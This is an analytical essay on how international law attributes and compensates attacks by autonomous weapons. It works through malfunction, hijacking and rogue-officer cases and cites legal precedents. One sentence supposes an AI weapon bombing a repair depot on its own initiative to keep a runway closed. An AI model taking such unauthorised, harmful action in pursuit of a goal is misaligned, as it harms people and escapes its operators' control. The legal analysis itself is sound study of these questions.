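The size of the majority supporting a binding treaty is less certain than the headlines suggest. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. A state open to negotiating may still reject the resulting treaty.

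Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay bans on weapons that target people. The Swiss view has some merit because the expert group must now produce a text. But the group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can use the same veto in 2028.

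Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar treaty could still require its members to protect their drones against takeover, which would help their neighbours, but it would not bind the states with the largest programmes.

### How international law attributes an attack

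Without a new treaty, the victims of an unauthorised attack have to rely on general law. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles setting out when a state is responsible for a wrong. The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own, and it must break one of the state's obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law.

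Soldiers' official acts are attributable to their state even when the soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. An unauthorised use of force can therefore still be an act of the state.

A state is arguably responsible for attacks that the users of its weapons did not intend. A weapon has no legal personality, so the law must look to the people who built, approved and activated it. If they are soldiers or officials, their decision to use it counts as the state's decision. If the state is responsible when a soldier defies orders, it would be odd to excuse it when a soldier follows orders and the weapon does something else. Excusing it would also let a government reduce its responsibility by giving more decisions to software.

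The rule on disobedient soldiers is an imperfect analogy for AI systems because it concerns people who choose to exceed their authority. When an AI system bombs a repair depot to keep a runway closed, the system has made something like a choice, but the soldier who activated it did not choose to exceed their authority. This difference is not a good reason to excuse the state, because the soldier's decision to release the system is still official conduct and nobody else is available to answer for what followed.

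Attributing an attack to a state does not by itself establish a breach, because some obligations depend on what people knew or how careful they were. A state can therefore accept that the attack was its own act and still argue that it did nothing unlawful. The commission's articles also excuse a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. A state that took a known risk can't use this excuse, so it would be hard to invoke for a fault that the state's testers had already reported.

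### First case: a malfunction

Suppose a navy's patrol drone mistakes a neighbour's customs boat for an attacker in peacetime and sinks it, killing six people. The sinking is attributable to the navy's state because its sailors launched the drone while on duty. Lawyers disagree on whether the UN Charter's ban on force covers force used by mistake, so the sinking may not have broken it. The neighbour could also claim a breach of another obligation, such as respect for its sovereignty, which may be easier to prove.

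In wartime, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. If the navy had tested the drone well and used it within its operating limits, it could argue that it had made a reasonable mistake, but that argument would be weak if it had ignored repeated reports that the software misread small boats. Test records and fault reports are therefore important evidence, and the owner holds nearly all of them.

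Criminal liability is unlikely. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the crew intended to defend the patrol area. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but a machine can't commit a crime, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent. Tan gives a harder example, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one and attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is liable. National law can go further than international law, because many countries punish negligent killing or neglect of duty.

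Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself if an "armed attack" occurs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force, such as minor border incidents. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right to respond to any unlawful force.

A later case involved an attack similar to one by an autonomous weapon. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms, partly in response to a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait in 1987. In its 2003 judgment, the court found insufficient proof that Iran had fired the missile. It also noted that the missile, allegedly launched from over 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that ship and was only programmed to hit some target in the area. Some lawyers conclude from this remark that an armed attack requires an intention to hit the victim state,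 while others read it as a comment on the evidence. If intention is necessary, a strike caused purely by a malfunction is not an armed attack.

Even if it is one, the reply has to be necessary and proportionate. The customs boat's crew could shoot at a drone that was still attacking them, whatever had caused the attack. Once the navy had admitted the error and grounded its drones, the neighbour would find it hard to justify bombing the drones' base the next day. If drones kept arriving and the navy said nothing, the neighbour would have a much stronger case for bombing it. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said it was a mistake, the United States did not retaliate, and Iraq later paid about $27 million for the deaths.

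### Second case: a weapon seized by outsiders

Suppose an armed group breaks into the same drone's control link and sends it to attack a foreign port. Owning the drone does not by itself make the attack attributable to the navy's state. The attack would be attributable to that state if the state had directed or controlled the group, or later adopted the attack as its own. If the intruders worked for another government, that government would be responsible.

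The navy's state might still be responsible for its own carelessness. The nearest precedent is the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, and the court never established who laid them. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. The court later awarded Britain about £844,000. A navy that knew intruders had taken its drone and warned nobody would be in a similar position, although the Corfu ruling concerned a state's duties within its own territory.

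It is less clear whether poor security before the theft breaks the law. The 2019 principle is evidence of what states consider sensible, but no general treaty sets a minimum standard for protecting drones from hackers. If a navy had left the manufacturer's password unchanged, as testers found with several American weapons, the victim would have a strong moral claim, but it is uncertain whether the law would support it.

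The intruders could face trial for murder, or for war crimes if they took part in an armed conflict and aimed at civilians. The engineer who left the password in place probably would not have committed an international crime, though a military court might punish the engineer for neglect of duty.

The port's government could shoot down the drone and might act against the group. Striking the group inside the navy's country would be much more controversial. The United States and some other governments accept such strikes if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the attackers, but many states reject this view. Force against the navy would have little legal basis unless the navy was involved.

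All this depends on proving that a takeover happened, and an owner has a motive to blame hackers for an attack it ordered itself. In the Corfu case, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be found. A victim could ask for the same treatment if the navy refused to release the drone's command logs.

### Third case: an officer acting without orders

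Finally, suppose a captain with valid codes uses the drones to attack a foreign barracks against the government's wishes. The attack is almost certainly attributable to the state. In the Caire case of 1929, Mexican officers had demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he did not pay. An arbitration commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. The captain likewise used codes and drones that came with the post. During a war the rule may be even stricter, because the law of war makes a state responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces.

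The state could argue that the captain was pursuing a private feud. That argument might succeed if the captain had used a personal gun while on leave, but it is much less convincing when the weapon is a military drone launched from a military base.

The breach is also clearer than in a malfunction, because the captain meant to attack. The captain could face charges of murder, disobedience and, if the attack targeted civilians in wartime, war crimes. Superiors could also be liable if they knew or should have known of the plan and failed to act. The crime of aggression would probably not apply, because it covers only people able to direct a state's political or military action.

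The victim state has its strongest claim to self-defence here, because the attack was deliberate and attributable to the captain's state. The victim's soldiers can't see whose wishes the captain was following. But if the captain's government arrested the captain, recalled the drones and explained what had happened, further force would again be hard to justify as necessary. A state is usually more clearly responsible for a disloyal officer who deliberately broke its orders than for a faulty drone launched by a loyal crew, because it chose the officer and handed over the codes.

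### Who pays for deaths and property

A state that is legally responsible owes full reparation, including compensation for deaths and damage, but governments often pay without accepting that they owe anything. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the deaths. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million "ex gratia" (as a favour, without admitting liability) to the families of 248 Iranian victims.

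The rate was $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. These rates give the total of $61.8 million if 164 of the 248 victims were wage earners. The money was part of a wider settlement of $131.8 million, and it is unclear whether any of the rest was for the airliner itself.

Some of the families sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, Koohi v. United States, because American law bars claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. The court gave the companies similar protection. Relatives of someone killed by a faulty autonomous weapon would probably face the same problem, even if the cause were a programming error made years before the battle. American service members' families face a further obstacle after friendly fire. The Supreme Court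 has barred most claims against the government for injuries connected with service, so these families depend mainly on military benefits.

Payments for property can exceed payments for deaths and injuries. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners marked the wrong building as a target. The United States paid $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

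Because victims have difficulty proving fault, some lawyers want strict liability, under which states would pay for harm caused by autonomous weapons even if the states had been careful. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone having acted with criminal intent. Crootof proposed holding states accountable for these violations as "war torts", by analogy with the civil wrongs for which people can sue in domestic courts.

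Under a 1972 space law convention, a state that launches a space object is already liable for any damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In January 1978, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, mostly for finding and removing radioactive debris, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The satellite was an uncrewed military machine that malfunctioned, and Canada did not have to find the error in its design to claim compensation.

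The same rule would suit a drone that strays into a neutral country, where the victims took no part in the fighting and have no access to its software. The rule would also give owners a reason to report faults and secure their codes. It is harder to apply on a battlefield, because the law of war accepts some civilian deaths from lawful attacks. If a state had to pay for deaths caused by an autonomous missile but not for the same number caused by an unguided bomb, it might use the bomb instead.

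If the owner is liable for whatever its drones do after a takeover, an enemy could hack them to cause damage that the owner would have to pay for. A treaty could let the owner recover the money from the intruder, but only if someone could identify the intruder. There is still a good case for making the owner pay first, because otherwise the loss would fall on the victims, who had no means of protecting the drones from takeover.

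Compensation at past rates may not change how armed forces behave. The US Navy valued one of the F/A-18F jets it lost in its 2024–25 deployment at $60 million, which is close to what the United States paid in compensation for the deaths of 248 Iranians, before adjusting for inflation. A government able to bear that loss could also afford a similar settlement. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove whose drone had attacked them, and a state that had lost control of an unmarked drone could deny owning it.
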